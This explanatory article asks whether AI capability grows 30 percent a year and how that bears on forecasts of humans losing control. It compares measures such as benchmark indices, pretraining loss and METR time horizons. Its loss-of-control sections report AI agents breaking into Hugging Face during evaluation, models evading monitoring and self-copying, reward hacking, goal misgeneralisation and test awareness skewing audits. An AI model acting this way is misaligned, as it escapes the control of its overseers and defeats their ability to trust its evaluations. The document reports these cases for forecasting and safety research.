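# AI capability growth of 30 percent a year: how to estimate the rate and what it implies for when humans could lose control

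## What the claim of 30 percent a year says

AI capability means what an AI system can do, such as write a working program or find a flaw in a bank's software. Forecasters often treat capability as a quantity that grows at some rate, and one estimate of that rate is 30 percent a year. People mostly want the rate so they can estimate when humans could lose control of AI systems. If that would happen above some level of capability, a known growth rate would let them calculate how long it will take to reach that level. But they first need to specify what is growing by 30 percent and what would count as losing control.

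Nobody appears to have published a measurement showing that AI capability grows by 30 percent a year, so the figure is an assumption to test. Several other quantities related to AI do grow at about that rate, or might one day, and it is easy to mistake their growth for growth in capability.

### How 30 percent compounds

Growth by a fixed percentage compounds because each year's gain adds to the base for the next. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows 30 percent a year reaches 130 after one year, 169 after two and about 220 after three. It gains 30 points in the first year and about 51 in the third. After ten years it reaches about 1,380, nearly 14 times where it started, compared with 400 if it had grown by a flat 30 points a year.

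Write g for the growth rate as a decimal (0.30 for 30 percent) and V₀ for the starting value. After t years the value is

V(t) = V₀ × (1 + g)^t

The doubling time T is the time that a steadily growing quantity takes to double. To find it, set (1 + g)^T equal to 2 and take logarithms of both sides:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 30 percent a year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years. Growing tenfold takes ln 10 / ln 1.3, or 8.8 years. Researchers report many AI trends as doubling times. The formula g = 2^(1/T) − 1, where T is the doubling time in years, converts these to annual growth rates. A quantity that doubles every seven months has T = 7/12, so g is 2.28, or growth of 228 percent a year.

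Compounding over ten years magnifies any error in the rate. A quantity grows 6-fold in a decade at 20 percent a year and 29-fold at 40 percent, so an uncertainty of ten points either side of 30 percent produces an almost fivefold range in the result. In some papers, growth is written as e^(rt), where r is a continuous rate. An r of 0.30 then means growth of 35 percent a year, which multiplies the quantity by 20 in ten years, compared with 14 at 30 percent a year. Estimating the doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage gives 2.3 years here instead of the correct 2.6, because that method works well only for small rates.

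### Inputs, abilities and the economy

A percentage about AI may refer to what goes into the systems, what they can do, or how their use affects the economy. Writers switch between these meanings without saying so.

Inputs such as chips, electricity, money and researchers' time are the easiest to count, and one of them, computing hardware, has its own 30 percent figure. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives that rate for hardware in general, and Epoch AI, the research institute that published the work, also uses it for the cost-effectiveness of leading AI chips. On that trend, a buyer gets 1.3 times as much computation for the same money as a year earlier. The trend does not establish whether a model trained on the extra computation can do 1.3 times as much, and that question may not have an answer.

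A newer Epoch AI analysis gives a higher figure. It divides the combined performance of all the AI chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent, which excludes 30 percent. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the newer method weights chips by how much buyers spend on them. Growth was 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The 49 percent is the slope of a line through all twelve quarters, so it matches neither period. Other inputs grow much faster. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed one-year rises of 160 percent (2.6-fold) in computing capacity and 360 percent (4.6-fold) in the capacity to run AI agents, programs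 that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Growth figures for capability itself are even further from 30 percent. Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters reported in July 2026 on the preliminary findings of a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly. The panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, which is growth of 228 to 700 percent a year. Researchers usually track this with the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Other measures don't translate well into a yearly percentage. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the best models' scores have risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before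 answering, appeared. The percentage growth therefore shrinks as the score rises, and it also depends on the score's arbitrary zero point.

The economy is by far the slowest-growing of the three. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, and the same UN panel, as Le Poidevin reported, thought it unclear whether productivity gains from AI would lead to any broader growth. So computing capacity can grow by 160 percent, the length of tasks by more than 200 percent and output by 3 percent in the same year without contradiction. The table below compares these rates on the same basis. Its last column is arithmetic, not a forecast.

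| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output since 1900 | 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| AI capability, on the claim | 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | 54 |
| AI computing capacity, one recent year | 160% | 8.7 months | 14,000 |
| Length of tasks AI can do, slower estimate | 228% | 7 months | 145,000 |

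### The 30 percent of "explosive growth"

The best-known 30 percent figure in writing about AI is a rate of economic growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as a rise in gross world product, the total output of the world economy, of more than 30 percent a year, and asked how likely it was by 2100. A companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), compared the past century's growth of 3 percent a year with growth ten times as fast, which would shorten the economy's doubling time from 20 to 30 years to two or three. Growth at the threshold would look extraordinary, but Davidson did not derive the threshold from any measurement of AI.

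The argument for taking such fast growth seriously starts with population. Over the last 10,000 years, growth in world output accelerated because higher output fed more people, more people produced more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. This feedback loop broke when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Output per head in the leading economies has since grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year, according to the full version of the study, published by the funder Open Philanthropy. AI that could replace workers might restore the loop, because companies can build data centres much faster than families can raise children. Davidson concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century, which is a weaker claim than predicting it.

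Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise economic growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the 30 percent threshold with the forecast of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US output over ten years. Ten years of growth at 30 percent would multiply output by 14. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, published by OODA Loop, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. It also quotes the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on a decade in which economic growth could be 30 percent a year "and beyond". Without the word "economic", that sentence could be read as a claim about AI. It is unclear whether the claim about AI capability arose this way, but a reader who meets it should check whether the percentage refers to AI or the economy.

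The figure also appears in the debate over takeoff speed, meaning how quickly the world would change once AI approached and passed human ability. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), measured takeoff by growth in world output. He described a fast takeoff as one in which growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. He expected a slow takeoff, in which output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year means 100 percent, so growth would pass through 30 percent in between.

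Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that advanced AI would by default kill everyone, rejected growth in world output as a yardstick when he debated Christiano in September 2021. He expected output to keep growing at around 5 percent a year until the catastrophe, because regulation and slow-moving institutions would keep AI's abilities from showing up in the economic figures. Christiano answered that any AI able to end the world would have weaker predecessors able to do nearly the same things, and that companies would already be making and investing enormous sums with those. Their main disagreement was whether AI's usefulness rises smoothly with its ability or jumps when it crosses some threshold. If Yudkowsky is right, 30 percent growth in world output may never appear, and its absence would not be evidence of safety. Yudkowsky also asked what anyone could put on the vertical axis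 of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested the amount of computation a given task requires, which falls as methods improve, but neither of them proposed 30 percent a year as the rate at which AI itself improves.

### What losing control would mean

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all worried, in the early days of computing, that people might lose control of machines. The usual modern definition of loss of control comes from a review of the evidence that experts write for governments. Its first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The newest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), makes the last condition a little more exact: regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

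Other definitions are less strict. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That wording doesn't require the loss to last, so a system that ignored its operators one day and obeyed them the next might qualify. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no consensus among the definitions in use, so they sorted scenarios by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. Their mildest category, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm but that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as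 human extinction. Even with the same growth rate, a forecast of when humans will lose control can shift by years depending on which of these the forecaster has in mind. The stricter sense, with no clear way back, is better for estimating a date, because a recoverable lapse can happen with quite a weak system.

The *International AI Safety Report* set out two conditions for loss of control in that sense. AI systems must have the abilities needed to undermine human control, and some system must use them that way. The abilities include planning and acting without supervision, deceiving people, recognising when a test is under way, evading monitoring, and making working copies of itself on other computers. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough. The level of ability needed also depends on the safeguards around the system. Better oversight would raise it, so a forecaster who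 treats it as fixed is assuming that safeguards will not change.

The second condition, use, could be met because a person instructs a system to escape control, or because the system is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users. Misalignment can arise without anyone intending it. The 2026 edition describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which looked the same during training as learning to collect coins.

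The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the setting in which people deploy the system as a separate, third factor. It covers how critical the surrounding equipment is, what the system can reach, and what its operators permit it to do. The same model poses a different danger in a locked test environment than in a power company's network. A growth rate for capability measures only the first of the three factors. It does not show whether a system will turn its abilities against its operators, or whether someone will give it access to critical systems.

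In February 2026 that edition placed the worrying behaviour mostly in laboratories. By September, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN Scientific Panel on AI, says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all met in a real system. That phrasing comes from Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chaired the 2025 safety report, so the two bodies are not wholly independent. People stopped the intrusion, so it does not meet the stricter definitions of loss of control. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable agents.

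Humans could lose control of AI suddenly, which researchers call "decisive", or gradually, which they call "accumulative". In the decisive case, a capable system might disable its monitoring and copy itself beyond human reach within days. In the accumulative case, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI until the decisions are too fast or too opaque for anyone to check, or people stop checking. Competition encourages this, since an organisation that keeps humans involved in every decision may fall behind one that does not. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this second route "passive" loss of control and distinguishes it from "active" cases, in which AI systems work to undermine oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control. Passive loss of control is often gradual, but active loss could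 be gradual too, if a system wore down its overseers over years.

A growth rate can give a date for a sudden loss of control if someone can name the measurable level of capability at which it would happen. A gradual loss depends as much on how fast organisations hand over authority to AI, and they could keep doing so even if AI stopped improving.

The *International AI Safety Report* found the evidence compatible with slow, rapid or extremely rapid AI progress over the next several years. It could not rule out that AI would gain the abilities needed for sudden loss of control in that time if progress was extremely rapid, but considered this unlikely if progress was slower. A quantity that grows 30 percent a year multiplies by 2.2 in three years, while one that doubles every seven months multiplies by 35.

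## Choosing a measure that can grow by a percentage

A percentage compares a change with a starting amount, so it has a fixed meaning only on a scale where zero means none of the quantity. A plank of 130 centimetres is 30 percent longer than one of 100, and it is still 30 percent longer in inches, because zero means no length in both units. Zero degrees Celsius doesn't mean an absence of heat, so the percentage for the same warming depends on the scale. It is 30 percent in Celsius (10 to 13 degrees), 11 percent in Fahrenheit (50 to 55.4 degrees) and 1 percent in kelvins (283 to 286).

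In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished ratio scales from interval scales. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, where there is none of the thing being measured. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has a zero chosen for convenience, in this case the freezing point of water. Differences on an interval scale can still be compared: if the temperature rises two degrees on Monday and four on Tuesday, it rises twice as much on Tuesday in any unit. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since 2024 as before. That comparison holds wherever the index's zero lies, but a claim that the score grew by 30 percent depends on where the zero was set.

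### Right answers on a test

The simplest measure of an AI model is the share of questions it gets right on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. This scale has a true zero, no right answers, so percentage growth seems meaningful. The best-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. That is growth of about 25 percent a year, close to the claimed 30 percent.

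But a model that guesses at random scores 25 percent, because each question has four options. Counting only the points above guessing, GPT-3 had 18.9 and GPT-4 had 61.4, and the growth rate becomes 48 percent a year. The exam results are the same, and the rate changes only because zero now means the score from random guessing instead of no correct answers.

Scores on the exam also have a ceiling. About 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025, which is growth of 2 percent a year since GPT-4 in 2023, and companies then stopped reporting the score. Models were still improving, but the test could no longer measure it. The share of wrong answers fell from 13.6 to 9.8 percent over those two years, a drop of 15 percent a year. Any score with a ceiling will eventually have the same problem. A score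 growing 30 percent a year from GPT-3's 43.9 percent would have passed 100 percent in a little over three years.

### From many tests to one score

Each benchmark is useful for only a few years, so tracking progress for longer requires combining many of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method close to item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. The theory places each person's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. Chess sites similarly rate puzzles on the same scale as players.

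Ho and colleagues replaced people with AI models and single questions with whole benchmarks. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If its capability is far below or far above that point, it scores close to 0 or 100 percent, and the benchmark gives almost no information about how good the model is.

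On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 2, GPT-4o has a predicted score of σ(2 × −0.23), or 39 percent, because the paper gives it a capability of 1.77. GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, has a predicted score of σ(2 × 0.65), or 79 percent.

Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a computer program estimates them from the scores. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and uses the formula to predict all 1,324 scores. It then adjusts all the values together to minimize the squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. GPT-2 and GPT-5 can be compared even if they never took the same test, because a chain of other models and benchmarks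 connects them.

Full item response theory uses whether a model passed or failed each question. Ho and colleagues instead used each model's average score on a benchmark, because question-by-question results are often unavailable. This makes the weighting arbitrary, since splitting a benchmark into two equally difficult halves would double the weight of its questions. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also probably overestimated, because few models have yet scored well enough on them to estimate it accurately.

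The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their number predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Still, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81 percent of the variation in results on average. It ranks models sensibly, but calculating percentage growth requires more than a sensible ranking.

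### Where the zero comes from

The formula uses only the difference between C and D. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty moves GPT-5 to 12.65 and the invented benchmark to 12.0, but the predicted score is still 79 percent. Both versions predict the same scores, so no amount of extra data could show which is right. Yet GPT-5 is 50 percent more capable than GPT-4o on the original numbers (2.65 against 1.77) and 7 percent more capable after the shift (12.65 against 11.77).

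The size of the unit is also arbitrary, because halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero point and the unit by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense test named WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. A model with a capability of zero on this scale would get half marks on WinoGrande, so it still has plenty of ability.

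The capabilities of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That increase is 21 percent of GPT-5's capability of 2.65, 34 percent of GPT-4's 1.60, and about 30 percent of the 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in June 2024. An analyst who divided by Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability in mid-2024 would have found AI capability growing 30 percent a year, and that figure would have depended on the choice of WinoGrande.

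Epoch AI uses the same method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but with new data and different fixed points. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values determine both the zero and the size of a point, just as the freezing and boiling points of water determine the Celsius scale. ECI scores resemble IQ scores in that neither measures distance from having no ability.

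Suppose the best model scores 150 and the index is rising by 15 points a year, slightly more than the 14 that Epoch AI reports. Growth is then 15 divided by 150, or 10 percent. Now subtract 100 from every score, and from every benchmark's difficulty as well. Every model is as far from every other as before, and every predicted test result is the same. The best model scores 50 and is still gaining 15 points a year, so growth is 30 percent. Other subtractions give other rates:

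| Subtracted from every score | Best model's score | Points gained a year | Growth in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| 50 | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 100 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes zero) | 20 | 15 | 75% |

If V is the score, s the points gained each year and z the number subtracted from the score, the growth rate is s / (V − z). Setting z = V − s/g gives any chosen rate g. A rate of 3 percent requires z = −350, and a rate of 228 percent requires z ≈ 143.

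The choice also affects forecasts. Suppose the best model is at 150, gains 15 points a year, and something important happens when the index reaches 200. The model gets there in 3.3 years, wherever the scale's zero is set. A forecaster who instead compounds 10 percent a year from 150 gets 3.0 years. Compounding 30 percent a year on the shifted scale, from 50 to 100, gives 2.6 years. These estimates differ more when the threshold is further away. The safe way to forecast with an interval scale is to divide the remaining points by the points gained each year, without using percentages.

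Dividing every score on an index by an early model's score turns later scores into multiples of the first, but it fixes only the size of the unit, not the zero. Suppose GPT-3 scores 1.00 in 2020 and the best model of December 2025 scores about 1.90, which is growth of roughly 12 percent a year over five and a half years. If the index was stitched together from benchmark scores, its zero is still arbitrary, and subtracting 0.72 from both scores would turn the 12 percent into 30.

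Raising e to the power of a score turns equal differences into equal ratios, so a steady yearly gain in points becomes a steady percentage. That percentage doesn't depend on where the scale puts its zero, but it still depends on the unit. On WinoGrande, where the slope is 1, a yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies a model's odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) by 1.73, which is growth of 73 percent a year. The same gain is growth of 30 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.48, and 200 percent on one with a slope of 2. These percentages are meaningful because odds have a true zero, but each describes only one benchmark. Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts capability to time horizon, and by that formula the same gain multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 in a year.

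### Predicting the next word

Language models do have one measure whose units don't depend on other models. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, in a stage called pretraining. To check progress, they run the model on text kept out of training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half and 1.39 for one quarter. The average penalty per token is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that average, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. Lower is better for both.

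AI companies usually keep these figures secret, but in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model, at about 0.76, began solving open problems in mathematics. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 means perplexity fell from 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1.

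Pachocki argues that loss has remained a useful guide while benchmarks have had to be replaced. Tests that suited GPT-2 were useless by GPT-4, and modern tests would have been useless for GPT-2, but the company could track loss throughout. New abilities also tended to appear as loss fell, though nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which value. Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He proposes that companies agree not to go below certain loss values until they can monitor the resulting models.

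A fall in loss of 30 percent a year is meaningful as long as the test text and the way of cutting it into tokens stay the same. At that rate, a loss of 0.99 would fall to 0.69 after one year and 0.49 after two. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced), puts OpenAI's unreleased November model at 0.732. Counting four years from the launch of ChatGPT, the loss fell much more slowly, by about 7 percent a year.

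A loss of 0 would mean predicting every token with certainty, which no model could do because some of what people write is unpredictable. Pachocki calls the lowest achievable loss the unknown floor. As models approach it, progress will look slow, even though smaller and smaller reductions in loss represent larger gains in ability. A forecaster could reasonably measure loss from the floor instead of from 0, but nobody knows where the floor is, so the growth rate would depend on an assumed zero, much as the ECI's depends on an arbitrary one. The avoidable part of OpenAI's loss has fallen by 17 percent a year if the floor is 0.5, and by 30 percent a year if it is 0.65.

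Comparing companies is harder still. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A loss of 0.225 for Anthropic's newest model and 0.732 for OpenAI's does not mean that Anthropic's is three times as good. Part of the difficulty is that companies cut text into tokens of different lengths, and a model has more to predict in each longer token. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting the loss per byte of text, which would remove that difference. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also tested its own MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data, using the same tokens, and got a loss of 0.819. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reproduces that result, which is a rare comparison between companies on equal terms.

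Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's curve, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. The loss then fell sharply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-running research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller extent to automation. According to Synced, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026, without a matching acceleration in the ECI. So loss did not reflect the rapid progress from 2023 to late 2025, and it may have exaggerated the progress in 2026.

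### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but lists three drawbacks of using it to set limits.

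The most important one for estimating growth is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Much of the recent gain in coding and science comes from this stage. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Synced gives the figures:

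| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 far outscored GPT-4o, though their loss was practically the same. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a lower score. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Pachocki had acknowledged, as one of the measure's weaknesses, that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity.

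Kaplan's second objection is that companies could distort the number once it mattered. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A developer could change how training winds down, train towards something other than predicting the next token, or test on text in an unfamiliar format. Each would make the loss look worse without making the finished product worse. Customers never see the loss, so a company could inflate it without harming its business. But to lower an ECI score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

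Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of perplexity failing to reflect capability. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, because it gives that token a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick. A switch to predicting several tokens at once would be harder to judge, because a company might have an honest technical reason for it. Even when no company is cheating, an ordinary change of method can put a kink in the curve that looks like faster or slower progress.

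The third objection is more about safety than measurement. If companies agreed to limit pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's automated audits of its latest models, those with larger pretrained bases scored lower for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan regards this as preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour during the audit.

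In Anthropic's own figures, the rate of improvement depends heavily on the measure. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026, or about 9 percent a year. It didn't change across the three Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025, while their scores on the company's version of the ECI rose by 10.5 points. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the unreleased November model, that score rose from 130 to 186.3, about 23 points a year.

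Those 23 points are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 14, so they don't show that Anthropic is moving faster than the industry, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both indices. According to online notes on Anthropic's evaluations headed *Epoch AI*, the company added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and few results connect its data to the public set. Kaplan's comparisons between companies are also limited because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration open to the public.

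Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination is sensible for deciding when to slow down, which requires several signals. But it doesn't give a yearly percentage, because it doesn't specify how to weight them.

### Scales with units of their own

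Some researchers have tried to measure ability in units that don't depend on which models or people take the test. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, helped devise one such test in the late 1990s, the C-test, which asks the test taker to continue series of letters, much like those in IQ tests. The difficulty of each question is calculated from the series itself, whereas designers of ordinary tests estimate it from how many people get the question wrong.

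The calculation uses a quantity defined by the mathematician Leonid Levin. Each computer program that generates the series gets a total, which is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it needs, and the smallest total is the series' difficulty. The series "a, d, g, j" has a difficulty of 9, and the next letter is m. The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a difficulty of 12, and the next letter is g, because it alternates between one pattern that runs backwards from a and another that moves forward two letters at a time. When Hernández-Orallo tested people, they did worse as the calculated difficulty rose, and their results correlated with their scores on conventional IQ tests.

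If a system's ability is the difficulty, in bits, at which it succeeds half the time, then a system that moves from 9 bits to 12 has improved by 33 percent. But each extra bit doubles the number of programs that a simple search would have to try, so that improvement requires eight times as much search. A further 33 percent, from 12 bits to 16, requires another 16-fold increase. Growth of 30 percent a year in bits would therefore require search to grow by a larger factor every year. If search instead grew by a constant percentage, ability would gain the same number of bits each year, and its percentage growth would slow. The percentage is well defined, but it isn't obvious that bits are the right thing to measure.

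The zero point is also somewhat arbitrary, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language can alter every length by up to some fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for very complex objects, but it does for series of 9 and 12 bits. If another language added five bits to each, the improvement would be from 14 to 17, or 21 percent instead of 33 percent. The C-test therefore needs an agreed reference language, much as the Rosetta Stone method needs WinoGrande.

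The larger problem is that such a test covers very little. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a short program that scored near the human average on several IQ tests and could do nothing else. We can infer much less from a machine's skill at letter series than from a person's, because a person's abilities tend to go together, while someone may have built the machine for letter series.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a measure called universal intelligence that covers every task a computer could pose. It adds up a system's expected reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to the simpler ones. The total has a true zero, but it can never exceed 1, so it couldn't grow by 30 percent a year for long. It also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can compute the weights for every environment.

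Measuring capability in hours of human work avoids several of these difficulties. Zero hours is a true zero, an hour is the same length in every laboratory, and the scale has no upper limit. Saying that an AI can finish tasks 30 percent longer than it could last year therefore has a definite meaning, which makes the time horizon the measure of capability that best suits a percentage. However, the figure depends on which tasks the testers choose and how long the people they time take to finish them.

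## Estimating a rate from the length of tasks AI can do

Most published time horizons come from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without supervision. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is growth of about 228 percent a year.

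### From tasks to a time horizon

The METR researchers started with 170 tasks in three groups. Sixty-six are single steps that take a programmer 30 seconds or less, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take between one minute and about 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. A skilled person takes nine minutes to find a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and eight hours to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer scores every task.

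To measure how long the tasks take people, the researchers then drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, METR used professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them the same tools as the AI, and paid bonuses for finishing and for speed. Its own staff did the shortest tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

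They then ran 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times on each task, and recorded each run as a success or a failure. Partial progress on a hard research problem usually counted as failure. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, and for each model the researchers fitted a curve to that decline:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task length, and σ is the S-shaped function used in the Rosetta Stone method. The fitting program finds h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The approach borrows from item response theory, but it bases a task's difficulty on human working time instead of the models' results.

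Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes. These imply a β of about 1, which reduces the formula to p = h / (h + t). Its predicted success rate is then 33 percent (59/179) on a two-hour task and 11 percent on an eight-hour one.

A 59-minute horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the horizon METR then gave for GPT-5, an agent built on that model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

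### From horizons to a growth rate

To get a rate, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line:

ln h = a + b × date

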